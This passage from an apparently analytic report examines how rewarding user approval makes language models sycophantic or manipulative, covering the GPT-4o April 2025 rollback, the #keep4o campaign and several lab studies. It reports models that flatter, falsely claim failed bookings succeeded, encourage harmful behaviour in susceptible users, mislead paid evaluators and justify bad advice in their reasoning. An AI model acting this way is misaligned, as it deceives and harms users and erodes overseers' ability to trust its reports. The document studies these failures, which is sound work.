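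Asking users for feedback partway through a task would bring back the interruptions that a background agent is supposed to remove. If the company waits until the end, users see less of the work, as with the installation log whose missing error messages made a failure look like success. A developer who returns after six hours to a working program and a short summary can easily test the program, but will rarely read every command the agent ran. If the agent deleted a failing test, the developer may well keep the result and thank the agent. To penalise the deletion, the company would need something other than the user's reaction, such as an automatic comparison of the tests before and after the task.

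## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta and Cursor deliberately compared versions of a model. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o was an ordinary product release, so there is no otherwise identical version without the new reward to compare it with. The case is still useful because OpenAI explained its training and its release decision in unusual detail, and its staff later described the same events to journalists.

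### From rollout to rollback

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and over the following year OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company tested many small training changes separately, combined them in one model and evaluated the result. In the April update, it wanted to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about a user from earlier conversations. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its existing rewards.

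The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives the example of someone who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

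On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a user's first message. This was quick because it required no retraining, but it left the trained model unchanged. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI published two explanations within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. In the second, on 2 May, it said that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the reward based on thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable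 answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not give the reward weights or compare versions that each left out one change, so the case does not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. Meta's trial with hearts is better evidence of a single signal's effect, because its versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

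An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the combined reward scores honest answers 0.4 points above flattering ones, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both kinds of answer equally often, the best policy flatters users this often:

| Changes included | Lead of honest answers | Share of flattering answers |
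|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 2% |
| Any one | 0.25 | 8% |
| Any two | 0.10 | 27% |
| All three | −0.05 | 62% |

A developer who tested each change separately would see flattery rise by only six percentage points each time, and might miss it without a test for flattery. Removing any one change from the finished model would reduce flattery from 62% to 27%. So even if dropping the thumbs reward had largely fixed GPT-4o, that would not have shown that the reward alone caused the problem.

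User preferences had also shaped GPT-4o long before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts the Wall Street Journal's report on how OpenAI trained models on users' choices between side-by-side responses, a method staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. People who worked on GPT-4o told the newspaper that early versions trained heavily on these choices had barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But one version did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on LMArena. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

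The late-March version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, had problems too. In a post quoted by Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman complained that the "last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these updates included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test against GG could measure whether users preferred the April update, but not how far both versions had moved towards flattery.

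### The decision to release

OpenAI checked the April update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
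| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns | Users liked it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had already instructed the model to avoid it in its Model Spec. The company's researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

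OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' unease outweighed good results everywhere else. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval had therefore counted twice, first as a reward in training and then as evidence for release. If thumbs ratings lead a model to flatter, a test that counts them will tend to record the flattery as an improvement. The testers' impressions were valuable because the testers judged the model against OpenAI's intentions and did not simply react to answers to their own questions.

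The Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous, and adds details missing from OpenAI's accounts. Engineers had made many versions of the update and put the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, called HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI released HH, so the A/B tests selected for user approval, in addition to any effect the training had.

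OpenAI first identified short-term ratings as the problem, but return visits, which might seem a natural corrective, favoured the same version. The length of the test matters, since a few days of return visits are still a short-term measure. Users who enjoy flattery may also come back for it.

The two sources differ on how clearly staff had recognised sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged it, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team's concerns were never recorded as a formal test result. But if staff had already identified the problem, the missing test is only part of the explanation, and the company also gave their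 judgement too little weight.

It is less clear why the A/B test went well when the public reaction was so hostile. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have disliked something that most people enjoyed or hardly noticed. An average can rise when many users are slightly happier, even if a minority is much less happy. Flattery may also become more obvious with repetition, or when people compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT gave all of them the same extravagant praise.

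The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH alone can't explain these cases, because it was in general use for only a few days. Altman and other leaders had begun to receive worrying emails in March, and the cases continued through the summer, when people were using other versions. Without a comparison group, the reports can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Still, the versions OpenAI kept may have done more harm than the one it withdrew, because people used them for much longer.

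### What OpenAI changed

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates. Willison found the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a technical outage.

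Testing for sycophancy is the easiest promise to document. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, OpenAI found sycophantic answers in 14.5% of targeted tests of GPT-4o and in under 6% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In early data from real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The figures show that OpenAI now measures the behaviour, but they don't show what score would stop a release. They are also more than a year old, and ChatGPT has since switched to GPT-6.

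Anthropic has reported similar improvements. The fact-checking note *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026) cites the company's finding that the Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. Each company tested its own models with its own method, so the figures cannot be used to determine whose assistant flatters less. An average can also hide higher rates in particular subjects. In a passage quoted by Willison in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, which it described as exceptions. Users are unlikely to find out quickly, if ever, that an answer about either subject was wrong.

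OpenAI's record on announcing changes is mixed. Its release notes for ChatGPT now cover model retirements and adjustments to how long models think. In September 2025, however, some users discovered that ChatGPT was answering sensitive messages with a different model from the one they had selected. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had announced such a system early that month, and that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later confirmed that it could switch models mid-conversation. Switching also complicates the feedback, because a thumbs-down afterwards might be a judgement of the new answer or a protest at the change of model.

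OpenAI had also promised users more choice over ChatGPT's personality. By January 2026, they could choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. These settings let users reduce the flattery they receive or ask for more. The remaining promises mostly concern how OpenAI's managers privately weigh evidence, which outsiders can judge only when a decision goes wrong or staff talk about it.

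### What developers say they optimise for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for. It said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to a useful product.

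That is a reasonable inference for many tasks, but people may also return because they depend on the assistant's reassurance. A company that aims for more frequent visits can therefore reward some of the same behaviour it would reward by maximising time spent.

Growth remained a goal inside OpenAI. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In his "code red" memo in December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should top rankings such as LMArena, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Low reposted. A person who had worked on GPT-4o recalled that training on such signals had given daily use a "'wow' bump".

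OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and safety systems. This is compatible with the memo, since a company can use more feedback while limiting its weight in the reward. Without knowing how much weight feedback had, an outsider can't tell whether the balance in December 2025 was safer than the one in April.

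Chai and Meta's AI characters team were more direct about pursuing engagement, while Cursor measures whether developers keep the model's edits, which is closer to the user's purpose. The best measure depends on the product, and ChatGPT is hard to classify because people use it to debug a program, decide whether to leave a partner or pass a lonely evening. An extra half hour of conversation could be a failure when someone is debugging but a success when they are lonely.

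### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. OpenAI described the new model as "less effusively agreeable", with fewer unnecessary emojis. Many users found it cold, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Protesters gathered on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model, about 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One user called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and said its sudden removal was a huge blow. Others objected mainly to losing the choice.

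Wu followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, to classify them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could give two reasons. People who post under a campaign's hashtag don't represent all users, but their reasons are too varied to dismiss as a wish for flattery.

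Users' attachment to a model is hard to interpret as evidence that it benefits them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence people to oppose its withdrawal. Their protest would then be partly a result of the training, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories in the formal model. But users may also defend a product because it helps them, and we cannot distinguish these explanations from the posts alone.

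OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, apart from some business uses that continued until April. One reason OpenAI (2026) gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) calculated that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the 0.1% refers instead to OpenAI's more than 800 million weekly users, the number would be at least 800,000.

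The interface had also made GPT-4o harder to choose. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports petitioners' complaint that free users could not select the model and paying users had to switch back to it by hand. If one user in twenty had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those able to choose it. That is still a small minority, but the 0.1% figure partly reflected the limits the interface placed on choosing the model.

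OpenAI did not keep the model, but it says the protesters' comments directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and the new controls for warmth. A few thousand outspoken people may have influenced assistants used by hundreds of millions, without the sampling or random assignment that would show whether other users agreed. Public complaints had also helped OpenAI recognise the sycophancy in April, which its A/B test had not revealed.

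The campaign was still running in October 2026, when its main petition had 23,930 signatures. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation had asked OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version. That version is apparently GG, which OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH, and which was one of the versions Altman had found too sycophantic.

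## Laboratory training on simulated users and paid evaluators

In a laboratory, researchers can train a model on one kind of feedback and compare it with the original, which OpenAI did not do for the April update. They can also reward behaviour that would be too dangerous to encourage in a live product. But the users are usually other language models, or people paid to judge answers to questions they did not ask.

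Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could change a chatbot that started out well behaved. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

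| Setting | Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is drawn to gambling, drink, theft or violence | Encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool always returns an error | Not mentioning the error | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
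| Politics | A user with a firm ideology asks about a political topic | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

A language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. Real users rate only a few answers, but the simulated users were bad at following instructions to do the same. The researchers therefore counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot to give the thumbs-up answers more often and the thumbs-down answers less often, then repeated the cycle with new conversations until ratings stopped rising.

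Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This is somewhat surprising, because the original chatbot behaved well almost everywhere except in some of its advice on actions, so training had little harmful behaviour to amplify. The behaviour probably built up because each round could favour slightly more indulgent answers, and the next round then started from a more indulgent model.

### What the booking user cannot see

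The booking setting shows how an interface can produce this kind of result. In one example, a user asks for three tickets to *Hamilton* and gives the date and theatre. The assistant calls the booking tool, which returns an error saying the database is down. The user sees only the chat, so they don't learn of the failure unless the assistant mentions it.

Simulated users gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned an error. After training, it often told them that the booking had gone through despite the error. At other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if it had not yet tried to book. The installation log example in the formal models involved the same problem, but its result was a proof rather than behaviour that a language model had learned from ratings.

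A product could remove much of this incentive by showing the result of each booking attempt next to the reply. Users would then see when a claim of success was false and presumably give it a thumbs-down. Asking for the rating after the traveller reaches the hotel might also work. The researchers tested neither change.

Their instructions also made it easier for the model to discover the lie. They told the assistant that its main goal was to give users a great experience, and that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. The instructions for the simulated user included the line "The user doesn't like errors." The original chatbot rarely lied under the same instructions, so training caused the change. Without the hint, though, the model might have needed more rounds to discover that it could hide a failure, or might never have discovered it.

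### Two susceptible users in a hundred

Most people who tell a therapy chatbot about a gambling problem probably do not want it to encourage them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population of simulated users. Most of these users gave high ratings to replies that discouraged the harmful behaviour, but a minority gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. The chatbot received notes on each user, supposedly from earlier conversations. The notes on the minority described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

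Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one pair of examples, the model gave opposite advice to two users whose messages and histories were nearly identical and who differed only in their character traits.

The rarity of gullible users offers little protection, because the formula for the best policy weighs the possible answers to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes the notes on the user. The best answer to a gullible user is therefore the same whether such users make up 2% of the population or half of it. Rarity only slows learning, and training only on conversations with extreme ratings can offset that. Suppose a company pools all its conversations and trains on the best-rated sixteenth. If every conversation with the gullible 2% ends up in that group,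 those users supply 32% of the positive examples.

The word "gullible" might have made susceptible users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other cues and made half the users susceptible. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because describing a user as gullible had made it more careful at first.

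In another version, all users opened with the same message and there were no notes, so the model had only the user's replies to go by. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. When the cues are poor, the behaviour also reaches users who never rewarded it.

Memory features like ChatGPT's can supply notes of this kind. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn what pleases annotators on average but not what works on a particular one. Thumbs ratings lack this protection because they come from the person who wrote the prompt, and the model may have information about that person.

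### Tests and filters

The researchers then checked whether two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language would have caught the change. Scores often stayed about the same after training, even for models trained only on susceptible users, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original. A quiz question followed by "I think the answer is…" does not suggest that the user is easily led, so it does not trigger behaviour that depends on that cue. A developer could look for the problem by examining the model's answers to the conversations used in training, but an outside auditor normally does not have those conversations.

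Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, so a company relying on those scores would have concluded the problem was under control.

Filtering worked better. Before training, another language model screened the conversations and removed those it classified as harmful. This reduced harmful behaviour in some settings but left subtler steering in others. The booking assistant, for example, stopped lying about its bookings but talked users out of making them instead. False confirmations are fairly easy to detect, but a remark about the weather in New York is harder to classify because it may be sensible advice.

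Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped either. When the researchers told a trained model to write down its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Its training had not included any written reasoning. Such text does not reliably show how a model arrives at an answer, so it is weak evidence of any intention to manipulate, but better evidence that bad advice can come with a reassuring explanation.

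### How far simulated users can be trusted

The researchers' instructions specified what the simulated users would like. A susceptible user in the overspending scenario, for instance, "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The experiment shows what training does with such ratings, but not how often real people would give them. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark that also tests manipulation on simulated users, warns that they may not reproduce real people's changing emotions, irrationality and ways of resisting pressure. Real users could be harder or easier to manipulate than simulated ones.

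Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that users go on to enjoy. They reply that they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to measure how common it is, and that the 2% result makes the average user's behaviour less important. This is a good answer to the argument that a sensible majority of users will stop a model from learning to manipulate people. It does not establish how risky a particular product is, which also depends on how often susceptible users rate answers and what else the company rewards.

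The experiment was harsher than the live trials on both counts. In the main runs, simulated ratings were the only reward, whereas Meta always gave predicted hearts less weight than helpfulness. Hearts were also rare. If 2% of Meta AI's users were susceptible and gave hearts at the usual rate of 0.1%, a million answers would yield about 20 hearts from them. A model could hardly learn to treat these users differently with so few examples, although a product with hundreds of millions of users collects far more than a million answers.

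The models were also small. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. A stronger model might detect fainter signs of vulnerability, or its safety training might hold up better, and we cannot tell from small models which effect would be larger. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, since theory suggests longer horizons give more scope for manipulation, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns.

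They did not use real users because repeatedly releasing such models would have been costly and possibly unethical. They cited another experiment from the same year for evidence from real people, in which paid evaluators judged less dangerous answers.

### Convincing paid evaluators

In that experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder to recognise. They used two tasks with known solutions. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

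The training rewards came from reward models and benchmark tests, not from the paid evaluators. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

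Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged answers from before and after RLHF. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| | Stories, reward from similar judgements | Stories, reward from arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
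| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the rise. In the first column, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because readers used the full three minutes for both versions and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

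The evaluators' comments suggest why the answers had become more convincing. The original model's answers often switched from supporting one option to supporting the other, or included invented evidence that had little to do with the conclusion. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more relevant, including made-up statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Wrong programs had become more tangled, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs passed. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

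### A dispute over the missing stories

The story results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 before passing it to the model. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all.

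A reward model without access to the story cannot identify the right answer, so almost all it can reward is presentation (how the argument sounds) rather than benefit. The model being trained usually could not work out the right answer either. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the arena reward model, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

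They then gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on having the full story.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that the missing information was deliberate, because people who judge long texts in practice have limited time and information. This is partly justified, since the user of a chat assistant rarely opens the web pages behind an answer. However, they had presented their set-up as standard RLHF and did not mention in the paper that the stories were missing or shortened. A developer who noticed that the model was not given the text it was being asked about would fix the problem before training.

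Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three cases and did not hire evaluators. A model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become more convincing, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this. The researchers also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. The programming result is still the more credible of the two, because most problems were complete and the reward was known to resemble the way evaluators checked programs.

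Micah Carroll worked on both the critique and the earlier study of simulated users. That study cited the evaluator experiment as supporting evidence from real people, and this evidence is now weaker. The critique disputes how strongly ordinary training on paid annotators' judgements creates an incentive to mislead, but not that training on feedback creates one. It treats training on users' own reactions as a separate matter.

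### Winning a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated an audience rather than individual users. Its members chose between competing messages, much as arena visitors do. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who read two versions, commented on them and picked one. The researchers trained each model to imitate the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

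The second method raised the models' win rates against their original versions from 50% to between 50.5% and 57.5%. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems. The results below are for the same method.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
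| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: encourages harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract gives relative increases, including "188.6% more disinformation" on social media. That figure is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or about three more posts in a hundred. Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter in the same setting, although its posts also became more popular. Some of the smaller changes are hard to distinguish from noise in the checker, which flagged misrepresentation in 0.68% of the original Qwen's sales pitches on one run and 0.98% on another.

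The examples vary in seriousness. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. Both statements are unsupported, but neither is the kind of lie that "disinformation" suggests. Populist rhetoric is not necessarily false, and some candidates would choose it themselves.

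People also preferred the trained model's writing in the one case the researchers tested. Participants compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training, and chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the win rate in the simulation. Simulated audiences can therefore predict what real ones like, at least for short advertisements. But misrepresentation rose by only about three pitches in a thousand, too few to explain a six-point gain over an even split. Most of the gain must have come from other changes in the writing, so a company might be able to keep much of it while removing the false claims.

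Results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography, populism and misrepresentation again rose on average, but disinformation in elections showed no average change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches increased while their win rate hardly moved, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing, whatever the audience prefers. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help to separate this effect from that of audience preferences.

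El and Zou suggest that real users may punish invented claims because they can draw on outside knowledge. This is plausible when a buyer receives a watch case made of the wrong material. Outside knowledge is less likely to protect readers of a news post, because most of them will never look up the number of deaths it reports.

### Reward models that disagree about flattery

Training on approval does not always increase flattery, partly because reward models differ. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, measured feedback sycophancy, the tendency to adjust an opinion of a piece of writing to match the user's. They asked models to comment on poems three times, once neutrally, once after the user had said "I really like the poem" and once after the user had said the opposite. They used GPT-4 to judge which comments were more positive. A model unaffected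 by the user's opinion should be equally positive whether the user liked or disliked the poem.

Starling-LM, a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model called Starling-RM, was far from this ideal. Its comments were more positive than its neutral comments on 70% of poems when the user liked them and on 7% when the user disliked them. But OpenChat-3.5, the model its developers had started from, was almost as sycophantic, so reinforcement learning had added only a little.

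Best-of-N sampling gave an even clearer result. Papadatos and Freedman had OpenChat write N comments on each poem, with N as high as 32, and kept the one that Starling-RM scored highest. Sycophancy fell as N increased. When they used another reward model, UltraRM, to choose among the comments, sycophancy rose with N.

They suggest two explanations for Starling-RM's behaviour. It learned only from AI-generated preferences, whereas UltraRM's training data also included human ones, so it may not have learned people's preference for agreement directly. Or it may have been too small to learn that preference, particularly if truthfulness was a more obvious pattern in its data. The first explanation is incomplete, since the AI that generated the preferences itself tended to be sycophantic. The second is hard to test because UltraRM has 13 billion parameters to Starling-RM's 7 billion and also learned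 from different data. A cleaner test would be to train two reward models of the same size on the same answers, one with human labels and the other with AI labels.

Starling-RM reduced sycophancy when used for best-of-N sampling but slightly increased it when used for reinforcement learning, possibly because the prompts differed. In best-of-N sampling, it scored comments on the poems, whereas a chatbot's reinforcement learning covers many kinds of request, and a warmer manner rewarded on other requests could carry over to poems. Earlier tests with Claude 2's reward model showed a similar difference between the two procedures.

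A developer therefore cannot tell whether a reward model favours flattery from the fact that it learned from preferences, or from another model's results. Testing a model is cheap compared with training it. The UltraRM experiment used 300 poems and cost about $300 in fees for GPT-4's judgements.

If the check reveals a problem, the developer can change the reward. Papadatos and Freedman trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise sycophancy from the reward model's internal activity, then subtracted its score from the reward. This is a practical version of the penalty on agreement in the formal models. With the penalty, optimising for UltraRM's reward reduced sycophancy instead of increasing it, and optimising for Starling-RM's reward reduced sycophancy more than it had before. The probe was trained on about 400 examples and tested under no stronger optimisation than a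 choice among 32 answers, so the experiment does not show whether it would still work under reinforcement learning.

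## Studies that follow users after they rate

A developer can collect feedback later instead of penalising flattery in quick ratings. It could ask users again once they know how an answer turned out, or count how many still use the assistant weeks later. After the April update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A later signal improves training only if it tracks the user's benefit, b, more closely than a thumbs-up does, which waiting alone does not ensure.

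### Rating advice after the outcome

People who rate advice immediately have to predict its results, and the advice can distort their predictions. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary RLHF therefore rewards an assistant for making users too optimistic. They propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate. An exaggerated description may still persuade a customer to buy something, but it cannot make the purchase turn out better, because the simulation does not take into account what the assistant said.

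In their main test, the assistant advised customers of an online shop. Each customer had one absolute requirement. The assistant could see a table of three products' features, but the customer could not. A larger language model played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and said which had served it better. For ordinary RLHF, it gave this verdict right after deciding, while for the hindsight version it first found out whether each purchase met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons to train on.

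In one example, the customer wanted the cheapest television that played 3D films. Option A cost $1,807 and option B $1,475, and both played 3D films. Option C cost $953, but the table did not specify whether it played them. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said that all three did, and the customer chose C, expecting to save $522 over B. The assistant trained with hindsight said that the table did not specify whether C played 3D films, and the customer chose B.

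The study scores a customer's actual benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Option B scores 1 and option A scores 0.82 (1,475/1,807). If option C cannot play 3D films, it scores −1, but a customer who rates the chat before switching on the television will probably prefer the assistant that recommended option C.

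Training a small Llama model on immediate ratings with reinforcement learning raised its satisfaction score to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit to customers fell to −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. Training on hindsight ratings produced a satisfaction score of only 0.41, but the average benefit was 0.18, slightly better than buying nothing.

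Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained assistants. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. After that, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted each return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
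| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so an A/B test that collected thumbs-up ratings at the end of the chat could have missed the difference.

This is strong evidence that hindsight helps when the outcome is a fact that the rater can learn. The participants had spent no money of their own, though, and the researchers had told them what to want. A shop can look up whether a television plays 3D films, but a model simulating what happens to the tenant would have to predict how the landlord, and perhaps a court, will respond. If the simulator makes the same legal mistake as the assistant, the simulated landlord pays and the rater rewards bad advice.

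Ratings made in hindsight also miss losses that the user never discovers. In one failure the study reports, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer got suitable racks and had no reason to complain about the extra $180. The researchers also tried giving raters full information, but a real customer rating a dishwasher a year after buying it would still know only that model.

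How long to wait depends on how quickly the consequences arrive and how much the user cares about later ones. Suppose a user gives each day γ times the weight of the day before. Liang and colleagues show that judging after N days can misstate the difference between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

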